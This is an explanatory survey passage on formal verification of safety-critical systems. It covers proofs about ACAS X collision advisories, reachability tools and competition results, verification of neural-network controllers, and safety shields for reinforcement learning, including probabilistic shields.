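The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent collisions between large aircraft. The system tells pilots to climb or descend, but never to turn. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) investigates when ACAS X's advice is safe. A state is unsafe when another aircraft is within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the pilot's aircraft, a region shaped like an ice hockey puck.

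ACAS X chooses its advice using a table of scores that divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to include in a hybrid automaton. Jeannin and colleagues therefore first proved which advice is safe in which situations, then compared the table's advice with what they had proved.

For a head-on encounter, their model has three equations:

ṙ = −s,  ḣ = −v,  v̇ = a

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, s is their constant closing speed, and h is the height of the other aircraft relative to the pilot's. The pilot's aircraft has vertical speed v relative to the other, and the pilot chooses the acceleration a. The other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Each new piece of advice is a jump.

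Advice such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" permits many responses. The model assumes that the pilot responds within a delay, typically 5 s, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the required rate. After that, any higher rate is also allowed. The proof covers all these responses by using the lowest path, which the aircraft follows if the pilot does the least that the advice permits. Every other permitted path lies above it, so if the other aircraft is always beside or below the puck on the lowest path, the advice is safe on every permitted path.

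For example, suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other at 500 feet per second, and the pilot responds at once. On the lowest path, the pilot's aircraft takes about 5.6 s to climb 100 feet. The advice to climb is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 500 + 5.6 × 500 = 3,300 feet apart. If the pilot responds late, the distance must be greater, especially since the model allows that aircraft to accelerate downwards during the delay.

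Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera X to prove that no near collision occurs if all the advice meets such a condition. The proof holds for unlimited time and leaves the speeds, the delay and the size of the puck as symbols, so it also applies to later versions of ACAS X. They also proved that an encounter at any horizontal angle reduces to a head-on one with a narrower puck.

They then checked the advice at all 648 billion combinations of values listed in the table, which took a computer cluster about eight days. A combination counted as a counterexample if the advice failed the condition but other advice would have met it. The first check required advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. It covered the 196 billion combinations with no earlier advice in force and found about 15 billion counterexamples. In at least 10 billion further combinations, no available advice met the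 condition.

In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 200 feet per second. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the other, 600 feet above it, is descending at 1,500. If both hold these rates, the pilot's aircraft passes about 560 feet above the other. But ACAS X issues a "do not climb" advisory, and if the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft pass only about 30 feet apart. The designers had found the same fault in simulations and were correcting it.

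However, the designers considered many of the other counterexamples false alarms. To avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily, ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if needed. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition, which accepts advice if later advice can still prevent a near collision. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, or at most 0.14% of all combinations.

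These remaining cases are more serious. In one, the other aircraft is 300 feet above and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 2,000. ACAS X issues an advisory to keep descending. The strongest advisory it can issue later is to descend at 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to avoid the other aircraft. An initial advisory to climb would have kept the two aircraft apart.

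The theorems cover infinitely many situations, but the comparison with the table is only a very thorough test of the listed values, and the real system also interpolates between them. The comparison also assumes that ACAS X has the exact positions and speeds. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some counterexamples may be harmless. The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is perhaps the most restrictive, since its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) extends the proofs to aircraft that manoeuvre within known limits by treating the encounter as a game (a later section covers such environments).

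### What the tools of 2025 and 2026 can handle

Size is a much smaller obstacle if the equations are linear, meaning each rate is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs. In the 2025 competition that Althoff and colleagues describe, CORA analysed a model of heat flow through a block with 125,000 variables in 41 minutes. JuliaReach also analysed this model, but in discrete time steps. Neither tool could handle a million variables. The heat model has no jumps, while a model of an electric car brake has only five variables but makes 1,001 jumps in a tenth of a second. Both tools verified the brake model in under 12 seconds.

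These tools also depend less on experts than they used to. The organisers generated random linear problems with up to 1,000 variables, which the developers hadn't seen. CORA solved all five sizes without manual tuning, and JuliaReach solved three.

Nonlinear equations are harder. Geretti and colleagues tested a ten-variable model of a car that follows a planned path through traffic, with small sensor errors and disturbances to its steering and acceleration. CORA, JuliaReach and DynIbex each took between two and a half and six minutes to verify it. But JuliaReach treated the disturbances as unknown constants, so its result doesn't cover disturbances that change during the drive. KeYmaera X took 27 seconds, but proved only that the controller's commands stay within their limits.

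Even five variables can be too many for some verification tools. For two coupled oscillators, JuliaReach needed 1.5 seconds, while CORA needed almost nine minutes. CORA's developers also had to split the starting set into 13 parts and add artificial guards by hand to keep the over-approximation from growing too large. Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time, and KeYmaera X verified only a simplified version, for the first 0.1 of the 7 time units.

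*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition for nonlinear systems, which again had seven problems, two of them with hybrid features. The five tools from 2025 took part again, along with PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates.

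## Agents controlled by neural networks

The braking robot in the previous section followed a one-line rule: brake at the first check at which the crossing is at most 3 m away. If a neural network controls the robot, its rule consists of thousands of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell by reading them where the robot will brake. But the trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so we can still ask which joint states it leads to. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* calls such a network, together with the environment it controls, a "neural feedback loop".

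A feed-forward network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and applies a simple function to z. The most common function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network is linear and easy to analyse. But 100 units can combine these cases in up to 2¹⁰⁰ ways, too many to examine one by one.

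### A network as linear constraints

In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues showed how to use a standard solver for this problem. They translate the question "can the system be in an unsafe state after n steps?" into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can take any real value and others only whole numbers. The solver either finds values that satisfy the whole list or shows that none exist.

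ReLU is not linear, so each unit gets an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If z is the unit's sum and y its output, the constraints are

- y ≥ z
- y ≤ z + Mδ
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ M(1 − δ)

where M is a constant larger than |z| can ever be. If δ = 0, the first two constraints force y = z, and the third then requires z to be at least 0. If δ = 1, the last two force y = 0, and the first requires z to be at most 0. For example, if z = 3 and M = 10, then δ = 1 would require y to be both at least 3 and at most 0. The only solution is δ = 0 and y = 3, which is the correct output.

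If M were 2 in this example, neither value of δ would satisfy the constraints, so the solver would wrongly exclude the input and might miss a collision. A very large M avoids this error but slows the solver. Solvers usually begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, and the second and fourth constraints then imply only that y ≤ (z + M)/2. When z = 0, the true output is 0, but this bound allows up to 5 if M = 10 and 500 if M = 1,000. The solver has to try more values of δ to rule out such false solutions. In their 2020 paper, Akintunde and colleagues therefore calculate separate bounds for each unit from the range of starting states.

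### A cart on a track

The environment must also be piecewise linear, which means that a linear formula describes it in each of several regions. One example in the 2018 paper is a cart of 1 kg on a frictionless track 10 m long. The state consists of the cart's position p and velocity v. Every second, the agent chooses a force a between −1 and 1 newton, and the next state is

p′ = p + v + a/2,  v′ = v + a

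If this would take the cart past either end of the track, the cart stops at that end. Further 0–1 variables select which of the three cases applies.

The paper leaves the cart's network open. Suppose it has two ReLU units and computes

a = 1 − ReLU(p − 3) + ReLU(p − 5)

This agent pushes the cart forwards with full force up to 3 m and backwards with full force from 5 m, and the force changes gradually in between. The cart starts at rest somewhere between 0 and 0.9 m, and reaching the far end, at p = 10, is unsafe.

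For one step, the program contains the constraints on the starting state, the two units, the formula for a, the environment's equations and the unsafe condition. For n steps, it chains n copies of the network and the environment, as in bounded model checking, and requires the last state to be unsafe. For n = 1 to 5, there is no solution. For n = 6, the solver could return this run:

| Step | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Force (N) | Active units |
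|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | −0.5 | first |
| 4 | 7.25 | 2.5 | −1 | both |
| 5 | 9.25 | 1.5 | −1 | both |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | | |

The cart reaches the far end at step 6 only if it starts at about 0.17 m or less. Simulations from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m would all show it turning round in time. The solver treats the starting position as an unknown, so its search also covers the positions these simulations miss.

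As with the two aircraft in the previous section, a violation between steps can still go unnoticed. If the cart starts at 0.18 m, its position in the model is 9.98 m at step 6 and 9.80 m at step 7. Between those steps, a real cart would have reached 10.03 m, past the end of the track.

### Complexity and unlimited time

The 2018 paper proves that reachability in a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, even for a single step. Running the system from a given starting state is an easy way to confirm that the state leads to harm, but finding such a state can be as hard as finding true-or-false values that satisfy a complicated logical formula, because Guy Katz and colleagues had shown how to encode such formulas in a ReLU network. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

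When time is unlimited, the paper proposes a forward search that continues until the set of reached states stops growing. Suppose the cart always starts at exactly 0 m. After hitting the far end it rolls back, and at step 11 it stops at the near end, where it began. It has visited 11 states and will visit no new ones, so the search ends with the complete reachable set.

This procedure's answers are always correct, but it may never finish. For example, if a system's only variable starts at 1 and halves at every step, each step adds a new state, so the set of reached states never stops growing, even though the variable never exceeds 1.

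An inductive invariant solves this example, since halving a number between 0 and 1 gives another number between 0 and 1. Hosseini and Lomuscio use this idea for agents with memory. Their algorithm computes a set of actions that includes everything the agent might do while the environment stays in the safe region. It then checks whether any of these actions can take the environment out of that region. If none can, the system is safe for all time, but a failed check doesn't prove it unsafe.

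### Tests on a pendulum

Akintunde and colleagues tested their method on a network trained to keep a pendulum upright by applying a torque 20 times a second. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which they approximated with another small ReLU network (a later section discusses the errors this introduces). The pendulum starts up to 2.8° to the right of vertical and may be moving further right. For each of four angles between 0.36° and 2.6°, the solver had to determine whether the pendulum could still be more than that angle to the right after exactly n steps.

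| Steps | Constraints (about 1,214 per step) | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,214 | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 2,428 | 0.16–0.26 s |
| 4 | 4,856 | 1.5–2.2 s |
| 6 | 7,284 | 17–20 s |
| 8 | 9,712 | 77–150 s |

Solving the program for eight steps, which cover only 0.4 seconds of motion, takes more than a thousand times as long as solving it for one step, although the program is only eight times as large. Each step adds 246 variables that must be 0 or 1, and the solver may have to try many combinations of them.

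The solver proved that, after enough steps, the agent had brought the pendulum below the given angle, and smaller angles took more steps. This doesn't quite prove that the agent balances the pendulum, because the check covers only the right-hand side, and a pendulum that had swung too far to the left would also pass.

Even a network without an environment can be too hard to verify. Of 81 true statements about single networks, the method proved 63%, with a limit of two hours per statement, and the best of the four other tools proved 69%.

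### Environments with several possible outcomes

The 2020 paper allows the environment to respond to an action in any of b ways, each given by a piecewise-linear function. Its specifications are formulas about all runs or some run. AXᵏ safe means that every run is in a safe state after exactly k steps, and "safe for k steps" is the combination

AGᵏ safe = AX¹ safe ∧ AX² safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ safe

To check AXᵏ safe, the solver searches for a run that is unsafe after k steps. The environment can respond in bᵏ sequences. One can encode them all in a single program, with extra 0–1 variables that choose the response at each step, or write a separate, smaller program for each sequence and solve these in parallel, stopping as soon as one has a solution.

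Deciding whether a system is safe for k steps is coNP-complete, so deciding whether it is unsafe is NP-complete. Branching therefore doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class than the deterministic version. Checking formulas that mix "all runs" and "some run" can be harder.

Reachability is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, as it is for many hybrid automata. The proof shows that a neural agent and its environment can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer whose head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The environment's state records the machine's internal state, the symbol under the head and two real numbers encoding the tape on either side of the head.

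One way to store the tape is to write its symbols (0, 1 or 2) as decimal digits, starting with the symbol nearest the head. Suppose the tape to the left is L = 0.02 and the tape to the right is R = 0.21. If the machine writes a 2 and moves right, that 2 becomes the nearest symbol on the left, so L becomes (2 + 0.02)/10 = 0.202. The head is now over the first digit of R, which is 2, and R becomes 10 × 0.21 − 2 = 0.1.

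These steps are linear except for reading the first digit of R, which a function made of ReLU units can do. The digits are only 0, 1 or 2, so 10R always lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. The function gives the exact digit on each of these ranges and rises gradually in the gaps between them, so it doesn't need to jump.

The system therefore reaches the state "accepted" exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. The result holds even with a single starting state and a deterministic environment, but it depends on numbers with unlimited precision. A real computer stores a limited number of digits and so has finitely many states, though two 64-bit numbers already have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations.

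### Tests on aircraft advisories

Akintunde and colleagues applied their method to VerticalCAS, an experimental collision-avoidance system loosely related to ACAS X. Once a second, it advises the pilot to climb, descend, not climb or not descend. It consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each has five hidden layers of 20 units. The inputs are the other aircraft's relative height, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally.

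In the test, the other aircraft flies level, 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, and they will meet in 25 seconds. A state is unsafe if the difference in height is at most 100 feet after exactly k steps. In the model, the pilot can choose between three accelerations for most advisories, so there are 3ᵏ sequences to check.

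At the slowest descent, the system was safe at every step up to the sixth. These are the times it took to prove this:

| Steps | Sequences | Separate programs in parallel | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 s | 4.4 s |
| 3 | 27 | 11 s | 23 s |
| 4 | 81 | 40 s | over 2 hours |
| 5 | 243 | 146 s | over 2 hours |
| 6 | 729 | 797 s | over 2 hours |

With separate programs, each further step takes roughly four times as long. If this continued, checking all 25 seconds would take millions of years.

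Violations were much quicker to find, because a single unsafe run proves one. At the fastest descent, the aircraft was in the unsafe band at four of the six steps, and the parallel method found each violation in less than 4 seconds. The method is therefore more useful for finding early faults than for proving a whole encounter safe.

The unsafe condition includes states that are not near collisions, because it ignores horizontal distance. In one counterexample, the pilot was initially descending at 22.5 feet per second and followed advice to climb at every step. After three seconds the aircraft were 97.7 feet apart vertically, which counts as unsafe. But the pilot's aircraft was already climbing away, and the two would not meet for another 22 seconds.

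In another respect the check is too lenient. A real pilot can choose any acceleration in a range, but the model includes only three. A proof of safety for those three doesn't automatically cover the values in between.

### Over-approximating the loop

The encoding above is exact for piecewise-linear systems, apart from small rounding errors in the solver. If a violation exists within the given number of steps, the solver can eventually find it, and every violation it finds is a real run of the model. Most tools for neural feedback loops give up this exactness and over-approximate the reachable states to save time.

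*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) replaces the network with two linear functions that bound its output from below and above over a limited region of states. This removes the 0–1 variables. The method then calculates bounds on the next state and repeats the process from those bounds.

The two functions preserve the connection between the state and the action. Suppose the next state is x + a, where x is between −1 and 1 and the network's action a is always within 0.1 of −x/2. A method that recorded only the range of a, from −0.6 to 0.6, would conclude that the next state is between −1.6 and 1.6. It would include the case where x = 1 and a = 0.6, although the network's action at x = 1 is at most −0.4. With the connection preserved, the next state is within 0.1 of x/2, so it lies between −0.6 and 0.6.

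Linear bounds are less accurate over a large region, so the method also splits the set of starting states into smaller parts and analyses each separately. Its computed sets had one-fifth the excess size of those from an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a slower kind of optimisation, and took 1/150 of the time to compute. It also handled a system with 270 state variables. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) note in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that the semidefinite method gives tighter bounds when it splits the starting set too, but remains slower. They make the semidefinite method more practical for groups of agents, such as a platoon of vehicles, by analysing each agent with only its neighbours.

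Forward analysis can raise a false alarm when runs diverge. Suppose a robot passes to the left or right of an obstacle, depending on where it starts. If the tool encloses all possible positions at one moment in a single convex shape, which has no holes or dents, that shape must include the space between the two paths, where the obstacle is. The tool then reports a possible collision, although every run avoids the obstacle.

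Backward analysis, which starts from the obstacle, avoids this false alarm. But one can't simply run a network in reverse, because a ReLU unit outputs 0 for any negative sum, and a layer's weights may map many different inputs to the same result.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for finding the states from which a neural network controller could steer an agent into an obstacle. The method first ignores the network and computes the states from which *some* permitted action leads to the obstacle. It then bounds the network's output within that region using ordinary forward methods, and keeps only the states where an action within those bounds would lead to the obstacle. The result includes every dangerous state and possibly some harmless ones.

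One can also use bounds on a network to build a finite model. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* divides the state space into cells and uses a verifier to list the actions the network could choose in each. A model checker can then search the cells. The method splits cells with several possible actions, since cells with only one add no error to the model of the agent.

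### The 2026 competition

Tools for neural feedback loops have their own category in the annual ARCH competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues report the latest results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems*, published in July 2026. Four tools took part: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 problems were the same as in 2025 and included a car following another, a quadrotor, a spacecraft and VerticalCAS.

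The systems have at most 12 state variables, and the networks have at most 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. A controller that used even a small camera image of 100 × 100 pixels would need 10,000 inputs.

Some of the 12 problems come in several versions, making 23 tasks in all. At least one tool settled each of 21 tasks, proving 14 safe or successful and finding a violation in the other seven. CROWN-Reach settled all 21. Because eight of the tasks are versions of VerticalCAS, the number of problems fully settled, 10 of 12, may be a better measure. The results were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach was faster. For example, its time for one double-pendulum task fell from 40 minutes to 14.

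The tools differ widely in how well they handle the quadrotor, which has to rise to a given height and stay there, starting anywhere in a range of positions and velocities. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and had to split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when each starting range was reduced to a hundredth of its width.

For VerticalCAS, the tools checked ten steps in less than half a second, but with the pilot's choice fixed in advance. In one version, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. In the other, the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. Always moving closer may not be the worst choice over many steps, because each choice can also affect the next advisory. The much slower check from 2020 covered every sequence of the three accelerations.

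Immrax models the network as adjusting its action continuously, whereas the other tools model it as acting only at fixed intervals, as the competition specifies. This difference reversed one result, because a controller that swings a pendulum into position in time when it acts every 0.05 seconds fails to do so when it acts continuously. As in the crossing example, a result holds only for the timing used in the model.

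The way a network is trained can make it easier to verify. In one problem, a robot must drive around an obstacle to a goal, using one of two controllers. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single states, to make it less sensitive to small changes. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.

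Two problems remain open. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run involves 500 decisions, and error can build up at each. The pole and the cart must also end up almost perfectly still. CORA succeeded only when the four starting ranges were each cut to 40% of their width, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting set.

The other is a spacecraft that approaches a second one and must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer. It appears to comply in simulations, but the computed sets grow too large to prove this. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The narrow margin probably contributes too. The spacecraft can start at up to 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the closest starting point is 0.403 m/s, so even a small over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set. JuliaReach proved the spacecraft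 safe when the range of starting velocities was halved.

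## Environments that act as opponents or by chance

Training had already fixed the behaviour of the networks in the previous section, so it remained only to find out whether some run ends in harm. If an agent can still choose what to do, there are three questions to ask about the same unsafe set:

- Can any run reach it?
- Can the agent avoid it, whatever the environment does?
- How probable is it that the system reaches it?

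The answers can differ. The slow robot at the crossing has a run that ends in a collision after three steps, but it could avoid every collision by never entering the crossing. If the robot rarely gets stuck and pedestrians rarely come, a collision within three steps is unlikely.

If the agent follows a fixed rule that leaves it no choices, the first two questions are equivalent, because the agent avoids harm whatever the environment does exactly when no run reaches the unsafe set. The second question is useful for designing a rule or for restricting an agent whose rule is unknown. Answering it means treating the environment as an opponent in a game. Pedestrians, for example, are treated as opponents even though they don't want to be hit, so that the agent's plan covers everything the model allows them to do, including the worst choice at each step.

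### Where the agent can still avoid harm

An earlier section mentioned a way to find the states in which harm is already unavoidable. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, give the calculation for finite systems. Let S be the set of joint states, U the unsafe set, and Post(s, u) the set of states that can follow s if the agent takes action u. Then

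W₀ = S \ U

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : Post(s, u) ⊆ Wᵢ for some action u}

The first set contains every state outside U. Each round removes the states in which every action might lead out of the current set. Wᵢ therefore contains the states from which the agent can avoid harm for at least i steps. No round adds states, so the calculation ends if the system is finite. From any state in the final set W, called the winning region, the agent can avoid harm forever.

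Ordinary backward search adds a state to the unsafe set as soon as one transition from it leads towards harm. When the environment acts as an opponent, a state stays in the safe set as long as the agent has at least one action after which no move by the environment leads towards harm.

The agent has to commit to its action before the environment responds. Tomlin and colleagues choose this order to be cautious. If the environment committed first, a robot near a waiting pedestrian could act as if it knew what the pedestrian was about to do, and enter the crossing whenever the pedestrian was going to keep waiting.

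The winning region also determines the most permissive shield, which allows these actions in each state s of W:

Shield(s) = {u : Post(s, u) ⊆ W}

If every state that can follow an action is in W, the agent will also have a permitted action at the next step, so it never gets trapped. If one of those states is outside W, the environment could move there and then force harm. A safe shield must therefore forbid every action that can lead outside W, but it need not forbid any others.

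### Shields for the two crossing robots

Suppose that whenever the robot is near the crossing, it can choose to enter or stay where it is. It still moves at the same time as the pedestrian, who always waits at least one step before crossing and is always away one step after crossing.

For the original robot, which leaves the crossing after exactly one step, W₀ contains the eight joint states other than (cross, crossing). The first round removes none of them, because a robot that is near can always stay there, and a robot in any other position moves on to a safe one. So W contains all eight, and the shield allows the following:

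- If the pedestrian is away, the robot may enter, because the pedestrian can get no further than the kerb in one step.
- If the pedestrian is waiting, the robot must stay, because the pedestrian may step out as it enters.
- If the pedestrian is crossing, the robot may enter, because the pedestrian will be away by the time it arrives.

The robot's own rule also made the robot stay while somebody was crossing, but the calculation shows that this requirement adds no safety in the model.

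The slow robot may stay on the crossing for any number of steps, chosen by the environment. The first round removes (cross, waiting), because the robot may get stuck just as the pedestrian steps out. The second removes (cross, away), because the robot may get stuck while a pedestrian arrives at the kerb. This leaves only the six states in which the robot is far or near. Entering the crossing always leads out of this set, so the shield always forbids it. This keeps the robot from hitting anyone, but it also means the robot can never deliver a parcel across the road.

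### Supervisory control and shielded learning

According to Tomlin and colleagues, Alonzo Church first posed this kind of problem in 1962 while studying digital circuits. Büchi, Landweber and Rabin solved it within about a decade. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham surveyed what is now called supervisory control, the theory they had founded for controlling systems that change through abrupt events at irregular times. A supervisor can disable some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as its breakdown. Like a shield, it doesn't choose among the events it leaves enabled.

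Tomlin and colleagues extended the calculation to hybrid systems. In one of their examples, two aircraft have to stay at least five nautical miles apart. When they come close, each turns right, flies half a circle and resumes its course. The calculation ended after three rounds and showed when the aircraft may begin to turn. If they turn too early, they can lose separation during or after the manoeuvre, and from some relative positions the manoeuvre can't keep them apart at all. A larger circle makes the manoeuvre safe from more positions.

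Shields were later applied to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such an agent normally discovers that an action is dangerous by trying it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training, from a monitor for the safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, but it has to include every safety-relevant behaviour of the real environment.

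The running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 94 litres to 100. From 93 litres, the level could reach only 99. Within the permitted levels, the learner can look for the one that uses the least energy.

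The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or let it choose and replace the action only if it is unsafe. Replacing actions also works with an agent that no longer learns. If the learner is still training, the designer has to decide whether to punish it for the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the substitute action earned. Giving it the substitute's reward creates no incentive to stop choosing unsafe actions, and even punishment doesn't guarantee that it will stop. The shield therefore has to remain in place after training.

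Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, a water tank and the submarine game *Seaquest*. Computing the shields for the first three took at most two seconds each. The shielded agents never broke their safety rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the tests, but in *Seaquest* the shield made no difference to the score. They regard the need for a model as the main drawback. In their game, the agent wins if the environment does something that the model excludes, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

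A shield also has to know the current state. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021) designed a filter for agents that see only images. A separately trained detector locates the objects that matter for safety, and the filter allows for an error of up to ε in their positions. The braking robot from an earlier section drives at 3 m/s, needs 2.25 m to stop and checks its distance every 0.1 s. Under their formula, the robot can keep its speed only if the detected distance is more than 2.55 m + ε. The extra 0.3 m is the distance it covers before its next check. The filter prevented all unsafe behaviour in their tests, even where breaking the rules would have earned more reward. But Hunt and colleagues point out that nobody has a method for verifying that a detector's errors stay below a given limit.

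### The probability of reaching the unsafe set

A Markov decision process replaces the set of possible next states with probabilities. It consists of a set S of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a function P, where P(s, u, s′) is the probability that s′ comes next if the agent takes action u in state s. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1.

Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability, over all the ways the agent might behave, of reaching the unsafe set U within n steps from s. If s is in U, then Vₙ(s) = 1. For all other states,

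V₀(s) = 0

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxᵤ Σ P(s, u, s′) Vₙ(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The second line takes the average risk after each action and keeps the largest. With a minimum instead of the maximum, the recursion gives the risk for the most careful agent. If the agent follows a fixed rule, each state has only one action and the maximum makes no difference.

Suppose the slow robot follows its usual rule and enters the crossing only if the pedestrian is away. In each step, a pedestrian who is away starts waiting with probability 0.1, one who is waiting starts crossing with probability 0.5, and a robot on the crossing stays there with probability 0.2, independently of the pedestrian. These are the steps of the recursion that matter:

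- V₁(cross, waiting) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- V₂(near, away) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- V₃(far, away) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009

The probability of a collision within three steps is therefore 0.009, all of it from the run that forward search found in an earlier section. If the robot could choose freely whether to enter, the maximum probability would be 0.1, for a robot that waits near the crossing until a pedestrian is at the kerb and then enters. The minimum would be 0, for a robot that never enters.

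A longer horizon gives a higher figure. Let y be the probability that the robot hits someone before it leaves the crossing, if the pedestrian is now waiting. For a collision, the robot must first stay (0.2). Then either the pedestrian steps out (0.5) or the situation repeats (0.5), so y = 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5y), which gives y = 1/9. The same method gives the risk for each state in which the slow robot might enter:

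| Pedestrian when the robot enters | Original robot, worst case | Slow robot, worst case | Slow robot, probability of a collision before it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| away | allowed | forbidden | 1.4% |
| waiting | forbidden | forbidden | 56% |
| crossing | allowed | forbidden | 0.27% |

The worst-case shield treats the slow robot's three options alike, although one is about 200 times as dangerous as another. The probabilities also show that the slow robot's rule is poor. Entering while somebody is crossing would be five times safer, because that pedestrian is certain to be gone in the next step and a new one might not arrive.

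But even a small risk adds up over repeated crossings. At 1.4% per crossing, a collision becomes more likely than not after 51 crossings, and at 0.27% after 256. A robot that works forever will almost certainly hit someone eventually, so a probability of harm means little unless it is given with the period or number of crossings it covers.

### Shields that permit some risk

One compromise is a shield that keeps the probability of harm below a threshold, such as 1%, but such a shield is hard to design. A common design, the δ-shield, blocks any action whose risk is more than a set multiple of the lowest possible risk in the current state. For the slow robot near the crossing, the lowest possible risk is zero, so this shield also forbids every crossing. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show that δ-shields can be too lenient in other systems,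 because several individually acceptable actions may together raise the risk above the threshold.

They also prove that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to crossing A or crossing B, where it can either wait safely or charge across and collide. Set the threshold at 0.5, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. A robot that would charge at only one of the crossings is acceptable, but one that would charge at both is not. When the robot tries to charge at A, the shield can't observe what it would have done at B. If the shield blocks the charge, it restricts a robot that may be acceptable, so it isn't maximally permissive. If it allows charging at both crossings, it also allows the unacceptable robot, so it isn't safe.

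Heck and colleagues therefore settle for safe shields that would become unsafe if they allowed anything more. In the example, such a shield might allow charging at A and never at B. They build these shields step by step from records of what an agent has tried to do, either in advance from a log or while the agent is running. A shield built while the agent is running may change only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could allow charging at whichever crossing the robot visited, which would again permit charging at both.

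One of their tests is a simulated drone that makes deliveries among obstacles and other drones. The agent was trained only for reward, and the permitted probability of harm was 0.2:

| Shield | Probability of harm | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case | 0 | 21% |
| variant of the δ-shield | 0.24 | 100% |
| built while running | 0.16 | 54% |
| built from a log | 0.20 | 66% |
| built from a log, without memory | 0.05 | 24% |

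The variant of the δ-shield blocked nothing and did not meet the threshold. The shields built step by step met the threshold and allowed far more than the worst-case shield, but they generally needed memory of the run so far.

All these shields require exact probabilities, which people usually have to estimate. If the slow robot got stuck in 20 of 100 trials, the estimate is 0.2, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.13 to 0.29. At 0.29, the risk within three steps rises from 0.009 to 0.013. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses such intervals directly. In its recursion, the agent picks the action with the lowest risk, and an adversary picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow.

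Their shield also avoids the dilemma of the two crossings by requiring more information from the agent. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the threshold. With each action, it must declare how much budget it would have left in each possible next state, and the average of these amounts must not exceed its current budget. In the example, the robot could assign a budget of 1 to crossing A and 0 to crossing B before the coin toss, which would allow it to charge at A but not at B. Because the agent commits in advance, the shield can accept every safe plan.

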